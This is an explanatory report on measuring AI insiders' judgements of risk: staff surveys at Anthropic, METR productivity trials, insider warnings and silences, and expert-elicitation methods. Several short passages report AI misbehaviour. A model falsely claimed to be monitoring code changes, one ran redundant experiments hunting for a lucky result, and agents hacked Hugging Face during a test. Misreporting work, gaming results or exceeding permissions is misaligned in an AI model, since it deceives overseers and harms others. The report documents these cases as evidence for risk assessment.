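Five of 16 people (31 per cent) at first gave a worrying answer about Opus 4.6, compared with five of 18 (28 per cent) for Mythos Preview. At face value, this suggests the staff thought the new model was no closer to replacing a colleague. Yet Anthropic judged that the model's capabilities had risen faster than the earlier trend, and was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than for any previous model. The panels may have contained different people, or the staff may have understood the threshold better the second time. Their idea of what a junior researcher does may also have changed as models took over the routine parts of the job. Chance could also hide a real change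 in panels this small. If 40 per cent of the staff had come to hold the worrying view, a random panel of 18 would still include five or fewer of them about one time in five.

By then the question also no longer matched the company's rule. The revised policy sets the threshold at a model that could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Replacing an entry-level researcher would fall well short of the first condition.

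Anthropic's main reason for concluding that Mythos Preview was below the threshold was that its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it didn't seem close to substituting for them, especially the more senior ones. Anthropic described this as a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking with employees and watching research being done, and acknowledged that the basis for it was hard to make clear to others. Thousands of hours of ordinary work contain far more information than 18 survey forms, but outsiders get only one person's summary of that work and can't tell how many colleagues would disagree.

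Anthropic published examples of failures to illustrate the judgement. In one session, the user found four factual errors in a technical tutorial Mythos Preview had written, some of them after asking for a fact-check. In another, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of them on identical code, in search of a lucky measurement. Anthropic found these cases by searching internal reports of problems for ones that seemed representative. People file such reports only when something has gone wrong, so the examples don't show how often the model fails.

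### What replaced the survey

Anthropic did not run a new staff survey for Claude Opus 4.8. The model was less capable than Mythos Preview, so the company carried over its earlier conclusions and added examples of failures from about 5,600 sessions of internal use. In one example, Opus 4.8 repeatedly claimed to be monitoring a set of code changes when nothing was running.

Claude Opus 5 was roughly level with the company's best models, so this reason no longer applied. Anthropic placed it below the threshold because the model did not seem close to replacing researchers in day-to-day use and AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It gave the same two reasons for Claude Mythos 5.1. The company did not cite a survey about replacing staff for either model, and relied on other evidence instead of improving the questionnaire as METR had recommended.

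Some of that evidence depends less on opinion. In a test called CoBench, Anthropic gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the true cause. Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its research staff would score at least 85 per cent, and treats Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model could not replace them. The 85 per cent threshold is also insiders' judgement, but they can state it before a model takes the test, and nobody can lower the score afterwards by arguing about it.

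Other measures are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic combines productivity estimates with data on how much its staff use AI and what they produce, but withholds some of this for competitive reasons. In its August 2026 risk report, it rated the risk from automated research as low, but its confidence had fallen further because its most concrete tests no longer distinguished between models and it saw early signs of possible acceleration.

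Dropping the survey was defensible, since a question about entry-level staff was a poor fit for the new threshold. But it also removed the public's only numerical measure of disagreement inside the company.

### Four times as productive

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them than they would be with no AI at all. METR describes this as a poll of 130 people on Slack, the company's messaging system. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was about four. (To get a geometric mean of $n$ answers, multiply them together and take the $n$th root. Two people who answer 1 and 16 have a geometric mean of 4 and an ordinary average of 8.5, so a few very large claims have less influence.)

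Anthropic argued that a fourfold gain in productivity did not pass a threshold that refers to doubling the pace of progress. Researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale, and each additional unit of research effort produces less than the one before. Using its own estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, the company calculated that AI had less than doubled the pace of progress. It thought that doubling the pace through higher productivity would take a gain roughly ten times larger.

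A simple formula makes the argument easier to examine. Let $u$ be the gain in researchers' output and suppose that progress speeds up by a factor of

$$m = u^{\varepsilon},$$

where the elasticity $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly progress responds to output. Anthropic did not publish its value of $\varepsilon$. But if it takes a gain of about 40 to make $m$ equal 2, then $\varepsilon = \ln 2 / \ln 40$, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30 per cent. With this elasticity, errors in the poll matter little: the speed-up would be about 14 per cent if the true gain were twofold, and about 48 per cent if it were eightfold. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5, however, a fourfold gain would be exactly enough to double the pace. The conclusion therefore depends much more on the elasticity than on what the staff told the company.

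METR thinks that most respondents, when asked about productivity, estimate speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken them without AI. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken her a week by hand. That is a large speedup, but the dashboard has modest value, and without AI she would never have built it because it wasn't worth a week of her time. METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents count such tasks and so overstate their gains. If so, the argument that progress had not doubled becomes slightly stronger.

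In the first weeks of internal use, several Anthropic employees credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. The company noted that checking only positive claims introduced some selection bias. The same applies to its conversations with the five employees about Opus 4.6.

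### Feeling faster and being faster

Programmers can misjudge even the direction of AI's effect on their own work. In a trial in early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source programmers to supply 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, according to METR's report on a later trial (METR, 2026). The programmers' estimate was about 40 percentage points out, even though they had done the work and recorded their hours.

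The reason is probably that no one can watch the same task being done both with and without AI. A programmer who finishes a task with AI in three hours has to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Anthropic's staff face the same difficulty, but their estimates aren't necessarily 40 points too high. They used much stronger models a year after the trial, which covered only 16 people working on familiar code.

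The programmers in the trial overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff also tend to overrate it, their doubts about whether Opus 4.6 could replace a colleague deserve slightly more weight. But the wording of the questionnaire and the one-sided follow-up would push the survey's result towards doubt. Nobody has measured either effect in that survey, so there is no way to tell which was larger.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. It recruited 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected over 800 tasks. For the ten returning programmers, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero change.

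METR considers even these estimates unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they offered. More programmers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off some others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand, the kind of task on which AI saves the most time. Some people also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

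METR concludes that the true gain is probably larger than its estimates, and that programmers are probably faster with AI now than in early 2025. However, it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much faster. The experiment could have been used to check self-reports, but its own sample had become self-selected. A developer studying its own staff could reduce this problem by making a short trial part of the job, so that fewer people could opt out.

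METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about what AI did for them. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. To separate value from speed, METR asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times.

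The answers are fairly consistent, and METR removed only 10 people for implausible responses. People therefore probably reported what they believed, but those beliefs could still be wrong. For March 2025, the median respondent recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first trial measured a slowdown in about the same period, though with different people and a different measure. METR looked more closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. In the two cases where it could see the resulting work, it was confident that the respondents had overstated the change.

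The sample was not random either. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and paid about 70 per cent of them. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, so the results may reflect the habits of people who like answering questions about AI or wanted the money. METR's staff and their contacts responded far more often.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup. METR weakly favours the explanation that knowing about the earlier trial made their estimates more accurate. They may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. Whatever the reason, the result illustrates the danger of surveying only people who share an employer.

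### Whom to ask inside the company

METR suggests that AI companies should put such questions to managers or productivity researchers before individual programmers and scientists. It thinks managers and productivity researchers are closer to being experts on what AI spending achieves, and may give better grounded and less biased answers. This makes sense for productivity. A manager can compare several people's output over months with what the same team delivered before, and a productivity researcher knows how easily people confuse speed with value.

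In the best-known precedent for estimating failures, working engineers were more accurate than management. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from NASA's management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one. The shuttles flew 135 missions before they retired in 2011, and two ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68.

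Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to reassure the government and protect their funding, or may have sincerely believed it, which would mean that they communicated remarkably badly with their own engineers. Either could happen at an AI company, where managers have a release date to meet and mostly hear about the model's failures from other people.

The engineers did not agree with each other, though. For the shuttle's main engines, Feynman reported that engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, while engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Management again said 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer's engineers knew the engines intimately, yet their estimate was more than 30 times lower than the NASA engineers' estimate.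 Loyalty to the product may be part of the reason.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because METR and Feynman were concerned with different quantities. A manager's comparisons are useful for estimating an average gain across a team. The chance of a rare failure depends on details such as a crack in a turbine blade or a test that a model skipped without reporting it, and the people who handle the parts or read the transcripts see those first. Judging whether a model could replace a junior researcher takes both kinds of knowledge, because managers know what the job requires from week to week and the researchers who use the model know where it fails.

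A developer could survey its managers and engineers separately, before either group has seen the other's answers, and publish each group's results. Both groups would get the same wording and could answer with any percentage. If managers said 1 per cent and engineers said 30 per cent, the company would have to find out what the engineers had seen before choosing a figure. Someone outside both groups' line of management should run the survey and contact people on every side of the question.

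It would also help to ask staff mainly about events, such as whether the model finished a week-long task last month without help, how often it claimed to have done work that it hadn't, and who noticed. Employees can answer from memory or logs, and colleagues can check the answers. The METR trial suggests that their answers about what would have happened without AI deserve much less confidence. Three months of improvements to a model that few of them have used for long are even harder to imagine.

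## What do insiders' public warnings and silences show?

Insiders who speak publicly about AI decide for themselves whether to speak and what to say, whereas in a staff survey the employer chooses the respondents and the questions. In 2026 a growing number of insiders used social media, the press and film to speak about the dangers of AI, but most of their colleagues stayed silent in public. Whether someone spoke depended partly on what they believed and partly on what they risked by speaking, and outsiders can't easily separate the two.

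### One resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

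Coxon can report first-hand what his colleagues told him, and he is one of few people who can compare two leading developers from the inside. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but felt locked in a race. Other insiders support part of this account. After he resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying", according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times.

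We can therefore be fairly confident that some staff at these companies privately fear a catastrophe. But "the people building AI" is a much larger group, and neither Coxon's acquaintances nor the members of a group chat are a random sample of it. His date for the catastrophe is a forecast, and three years of pretraining work probably taught him a lot about how fast models improve but less about whether a superhuman system would kill people. Whether the companies behave responsibly is a question of values as well as facts.

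It also matters whether an insider knows something that outsiders don't. Coxon said his concern had increased because of incidents such as the hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test in July. By September the hack was public, so anyone could weigh the same evidence. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made a similar complaint in 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They offered few details, perhaps because of the agreements, so readers had nothing specific to check.

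### Twelve filmed interviews

Later in September, the non-profit Palisade Research, which tests what AI systems can do and what they try to do, published video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on a website called frominside.ai. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports that Palisade had filmed 22 people and released 12 of the interviews. Palisade acknowledges on the site that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. It also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. One of the 12 interviews is with Palisade's founder, Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic employee.

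Two of the interviewees gave numbers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, which he called a ridiculously high figure, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Other insiders gave estimates elsewhere that month. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of them, with the conditions attached:

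| Insider | Estimate | Time horizon | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Ten years | None given |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None quoted | None quoted |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None given | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

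These figures can't be averaged, because they cover different periods and assume different conditions. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years would mean about 1 per cent a year, and 70 per cent over three years would mean about 33 per cent a year. Williams's figure also applies only if nobody regulates or slows AI. Someone who agreed with him, but thought that condition had an even chance of being met and that the risk was otherwise negligible, would put the overall chance at 35 per cent. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Hubinger said the risk from present models is low, so his 10 per cent is about systems that do not exist yet.

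The range of 10 to 50 per cent in the videos doesn't show what most staff think. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 are very worried. If one in five of the worried researchers and one in ninety of the others agree to a filmed interview, the film-makers get 20 worried people and 10 others. Two thirds of the interviewees would be worried, compared with a tenth of the researchers. Palisade's choice of which interviews to release first could change the proportions again.

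The interviews are more useful for learning how insiders reason. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Ladish left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Two people with similar fears made opposite decisions, which weakens the common argument that staff who stay can't really be worried.

### A survey with a list, and few replies

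AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed a much wider group since 2016. It announced its latest results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, so the answers predate the Hugging Face attack by more than a year.

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, describes an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. It received 2,052 replies, or about 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It asked about the chance of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity in three differently worded versions, and the 1,489 pooled answers had a mean of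 18.2 per cent. Of these respondents, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. For the general version alone, the median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

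AI Impacts invited everyone on a defined list, which is much better than asking one's contacts, but about nine in ten of those invited did not reply. About 759 respondents, or 4 per cent of the addresses on the list, gave at least 10 per cent. From the survey data alone, the true share could be anywhere from 4 per cent, if all the non-respondents would have given a lower figure, to 96 per cent, if they all would have given at least 10 per cent.

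Neither extreme is plausible, so it helps to ask how strongly worry would have to affect replies. Let $s$ be the share of all invited researchers who put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and suppose that they are $k$ times as likely to reply as the others. The share among respondents is then

$$\frac{ks}{ks + (1-s)}.$$

If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others ($k = 2$), an observed 51 per cent would correspond to a true share of about 34 per cent. If they were half as likely, the true share would be about 68 per cent. In both cases, at least a substantial minority of these researchers would take the risk seriously, so the survey is decent evidence that the worry extends beyond a few outspoken insiders.

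In 2023, AI Impacts compared reply rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. This is reassuring about characteristics it could look up, such as where people work, but nobody can look up how worried the non-respondents were. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the question got similar answers that year, but this doesn't solve the problem, because every version went to people who had chosen to reply.

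The survey also can't replace asking insiders. Its authors think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading developers, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. A typical respondent may know a lot about machine learning but nothing about unreleased models.

Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked nearly 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. The most frequent answer was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, and Portfolio reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent when asked for a number and still mention fraud first when asked what worries them. The open question measures what comes to mind, while the AI Impacts question gets a number even from people who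 had never thought about one.

Insiders may also take their number from other people. Hubinger and Nanda both start at 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" while adding that nobody knows how to estimate it. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10 per cent. He concluded that they were probably echoing published polls and other human writing, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources. Human insiders read the same polls, so when several of them give the same round figure, their estimates may be far from independent.

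### What a signature counts

The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* had over 1,250 signatures when Information Age published *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. Signatories included researchers and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI, Google DeepMind and other companies.

Signatures can set a minimum for the share of a company's employees who were willing to endorse a text in public. If 300 of a company's 4,000 employees signed, that minimum is 7.5 per cent. The share who agree with the text could be anything from there to 100 per cent, because an employee may not have signed because she disagreed, never saw it, feared her manager's reaction or found it too weak. Irving, for instance, told Reuters that companies overstate how much the problem is one of coordination, and that they could stop on their own. The minimum also has to be calculated separately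 for each company, excluding former employees and outside researchers. Dividing all 1,250 signatures by one company's headcount would make it too high.

The number of signatures is a minimum count only of people who supported the letter's actual wording. Information Age describes the letter as begging the US government to slow AI down, but the passage it quotes is milder. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. A researcher could sign that while wanting development to continue at its current speed. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent of respondents said slower global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29 per cent chose the current speed and 34 per cent chose faster progress.

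Signing an open letter is also a smaller sacrifice than resigning, especially when colleagues are signing too. The Irish Times reports that some AI workers joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed.

### Reasons to speak and reasons not to

Money is the most obvious reason for silence. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public within the next year, and employees who hold equity could lose a lot if a warning led to a pause. Contracts can add to the pressure. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had made employees sign strict non-disparagement agreements. Departing staff who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, until OpenAI dropped the terms after an outcry in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who appears in the frominside.ai videos, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. He is unlikely to have risked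 that much to advance his career, so his warning was probably sincere, though his forecasts could still be wrong.

Other incentives encourage people to speak. Coxon's best-known post had 24.1 million views within two days, and a person who becomes known for a warning may find work with campaigners, journalists or governments. Conviction probably matters more to most people who speak out, but it causes a subtler bias. Fortune reported that a reputation for safety was helping companies to attract talent. If a company hires people because they worry about AI, its staff will be worried whatever they see at work. To find out whether inside knowledge affected their views, an interviewer should ask what they believed before they joined and which event, if any, changed their minds.

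Sceptics also suspect that warnings are a form of advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to distrust what she said because the lab pays her. It is reasonable to suspect advertising when a company warns about rivals or, in general terms, about its own future products. Advertising is a poor explanation for Coxon's posts, because he accused his employer of irresponsibility shortly before a planned share sale, though a company can still profit from a warning it did not arrange.

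### How much silence reveals

When speaking out is risky, an insider's silence is weak evidence that she is not worried. Suppose half of a company's staff are very worried, and one in twenty of the worried says so in public. If a particular employee stays silent, the chance that she is very worried falls from 50 per cent to 49. If people felt safer and four in five of the worried spoke out, her silence would lower it to 17 per cent.

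This chance can also change quickly. Hubinger and others went public within days of Coxon's posts. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, said that people had kept quiet because they feared seeming alarmist, and described "a bit of a dam break". The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that people hide unpopular views until enough others have voiced them, so a small event can prompt many statements at once with little change in what anyone believes. Here, insiders may have become both more worried and more willing to speak, as the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed staff in July. The people who followed Coxon revealed existing opinions, but the timing of their statements isn't independent evidence that the danger had grown that week.

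*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency study in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. 54 per cent said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent cited fear of losing equity.

The question was broader than the headline, because it covered keeping quiet about "a safety, capability, or accuracy" concern. The 82 per cent would therefore include an engineer who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought that their company overstated its AI's abilities, and some of the unspoken concerns may well have been about that. The share who had kept quiet about safety could be anything up to 82 per cent. Respondents also counted if they had kept quiet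 only once in their career. To extend the result to AI workers in general, a reader would need to know how many people responded, how the agency found them, and who counted as an "AI worker", a term that could cover both a researcher at OpenAI and someone who adds a chatbot to a shopping site.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns, limits its anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers their awareness of concerns, the barriers to speaking up and the channels for doing so. Coventry University helped develop it, and the university's ethics board approved it. AIWI plans to publish a report.

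AIWI has to confirm that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are. It uses four checks:

- It considers the route by which a respondent reached the survey, since it recruits through particular channels.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people move through the questions.
- It includes trivial questions that only someone inside the company should be able to answer.
- It removes responses that contradict themselves once the data are in.

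These checks should stop casual impostors. They are less likely to catch a recent ex-employee, who knows the same trivia, or a manager who wants the results to look reassuring. AIWI tries to remove the manager's motive by promising not to compare or rank companies. Anonymity also limits the checks, because respondents may skip any question, including the name of their employer. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, yet says that it monitors metadata on survey completion to detect impostors. A frightened employee who notices this might abandon the survey.

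Verifying that every respondent is genuine would not make the sample representative, because the survey could still attract mainly people with a grievance or miss the most frightened.

### Reports from the cockpit

Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report incidents and near misses confidentially, and NASA removes their names. Someone who broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This gives people a reason to report that doesn't depend on how worried they are.

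Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) have revealed many hazards, but NASA warns that they can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report. As with signatures, the number of reports gives a minimum, so if 800 pilots each describe a separate deviation from course, at least 800 happened.

NASA also wanted rates, so it set up the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). Between 2001 and 2004, interviewers telephoned more than 20,000 randomly selected airline pilots, and about 80 per cent of those they approached took part. The pilots reported how many times particular events had happened to them in a recent period, usually 60 days, and how many hours they had flown. Dividing events by flying hours gives a rate. If 1,000 pilots flew 130 hours each and reported 26 bird strikes, the rate would be one strike per 5,000 pilot-hours. An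 analyst would still have to allow for two pilots in the same cockpit reporting the same strike.

The Associated Press spent more than a year asking NASA for its pilot survey data. In 2007 NASA refused, arguing that publication could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. The AP reported that pilots had described at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions in the air and runway incursions as other government systems had recorded. NASA released an edited version at the end of the year, after a congressional hearing, but its administrator, Michael Griffin, questioned the reliability of the results.

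Some of the doubts were justified. The National Research Council reviewed the project in 2009 and advised against using the public data to estimate rates or trends. NASA had drawn its sample from a public FAA register from which pilots could remove their names, and its method of identifying airline pilots over-represented those who flew larger aircraft. The reviewers also criticised some of the questions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged the design more favourably that year but agreed that the sampling complicated any analysis. Even a random sample with a high response rate had produced disputed figures, partly because the register was incomplete.

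An AI developer knows all its employees, so it has a better list to sample from than NASA had. An outside body could draw a random sample from the staff list, guarantee confidentiality, and ask how many times in the past 60 days each person saw an agent exceed its permissions or held back a safety concern in a meeting. This would measure what the Movchan study was meant to measure. A permanent channel like ASRS, which protects people who report from punishment, would collect details of rare events that a sample would miss. Neither method would help much with Irving's coin toss, because there are no past extinctions to count. To avoid a dispute like NASA's, the outside body would need to hold the data itself, and the developer would have to agree to publication before anyone had seen the answers.

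## How are domain experts' judgements collected and combined?

Some AI risks, such as human extinction or an epidemic that a chatbot helped to cause, have no past cases to count, so researchers have to ask specialists for estimates. The way they ask affects the answer. In an open meeting, junior people may adjust their estimates towards whatever the professor said first, and "unlikely" can mean 5 per cent to one specialist and 40 per cent to another. An elicitation is a set procedure that tries to avoid these problems. Much of the work on AI risk uses either the Delphi study or a newer variant called the IDEA protocol.

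### A Delphi study, round by round

Researchers at RAND, an American defence research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts receive the same briefing material, and each privately gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the answers, including the reasons behind the unusual ones. The experts then answer again, and this repeats until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is complete. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody can defer to the most senior member, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

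Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND described an early example in 1963. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 by the fifth questionnaire.

The experts' answers ended up much closer together, but not necessarily closer to the truth. An expert may change an answer because a colleague has pointed out a forgotten factor, or just because it is uncomfortable to be far from the middle. Researchers can help readers tell which happened by publishing the first-round answers as well as the last, with the reasons people gave for changing theirs.

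The method is also slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round study takes three to four months. The US nuclear regulator's 1990 risk assessment of five power plants involved several hundred experts and took several years.

### Four questions instead of one

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Victoria Hemming and colleagues, who work on environmental decisions, published a practical guide to it in 2018. It has four steps:

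1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a first estimate.
2. The group sees all the first estimates and discusses them, while a facilitator asks for reasons and clears up ambiguous wording.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The researchers combine the second estimates.

The experts talk to each other directly, unlike in a classic Delphi study, to share evidence and make sure they are all answering the same question. They don't have to agree at the end.

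Under IDEA, the researcher asks each expert for the lowest plausible value of a quantity, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first makes experts think of reasons for a low and a high answer before settling on a best guess. Experts choose a range that feels natural and then state how sure they are of it, because people who are told to give a 90 per cent range usually make it too narrow.

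Different experts will state different levels of confidence, so researchers stretch or shrink the ranges to a common level. With lowest value $L$, highest value $U$, best guess $B$, stated confidence $c$ and common level $t$, the usual rule is

$$L' = B - (B-L)\frac{t}{c}, \qquad U' = B + (U-B)\frac{t}{c}.$$

Suppose an expert thinks that between 10 and 40 per cent of a certain kind of attack would succeed, with a best guess of 20 per cent and 60 per cent confidence in the range. To convert this to a 90 per cent range, researchers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 1.5, which gives 5 to 50 per cent. This rule is a convention, and the expert might have chosen a different 90 per cent range herself. If her lowest value had been 5 per cent, the rule would give minus 2.5 per cent, and the researchers would have to raise it to zero.

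### Should every expert count equally?

The simplest way to combine estimates is to average them. If three experts put the chance of an event at 10, 40 and 20 per cent, the equal-weight average is about 23 per cent. Equal weighting avoids having to decide who is the better judge, but it gives an expert who is usually wrong as much influence as one who is usually right.

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a remedy, now known as the classical model, in his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer "seed questions", whose answers the researcher knows and they do not. For each question, they give three values, which they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers to the seed questions will fall into these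 intervals in the proportions $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$.

Let $s$ be the proportions that actually occurred over $N$ test questions. The mismatch between the two is

$$D(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i},$$

and the calibration score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2N\,D(s,p)\right),$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Roughly, $C$ is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near 1 is excellent and a score near 0 is terrible.

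Calibration alone would reward people who always give enormous ranges, so Cooke also measures informativeness. For each question, the researcher sets a background range that is slightly wider than all the experts' answers together. If $b_i$ is the share of that background inside the expert's interval $i$, her informativeness on the question is

$$K = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{b_i},$$

averaged over all the questions. (This is for a background on an ordinary scale. Researchers use a logarithmic one for quantities that span many orders of magnitude.) Narrower ranges score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to $C \times K$, or zero if $C$ falls below a cut-off, often 0.05.

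In the following invented example, three experts each answered 20 test questions. If an expert were perfectly calibrated, we would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values to fall in the four intervals.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 2, 8, 8, 2 |
| Share of the background covered by the 5–95% range | 30% | 4% | 12% |
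| Calibration $C$ | 0.97 | 0.006 | 0.62 |
| Informativeness $K$ | 0.79 | 2.58 | 1.60 |
| $C \times K$ | 0.77 | 0.015 | 0.99 |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 44% | 0 | 56% |
| Estimate for the real question | 10% | 40% | 20% |

For Expert C, the mismatch $D$ is 0.044. Multiplying by $2N = 40$ gives 1.78, and a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds that 62 per cent of the time. Expert B gives narrow ranges, but the truth fell outside them eight times instead of the expected two, so her judgements get no weight. Expert A is better calibrated than Expert C but gets less weight because his ranges are so wide. The combined estimate is $0.44 \times 10 + 0.56 \times 20$, about 16 per cent instead of 23. When the experts estimate an uncertain quantity instead of the chance of one event, the researcher mixes their whole probability distributions using the same weights.

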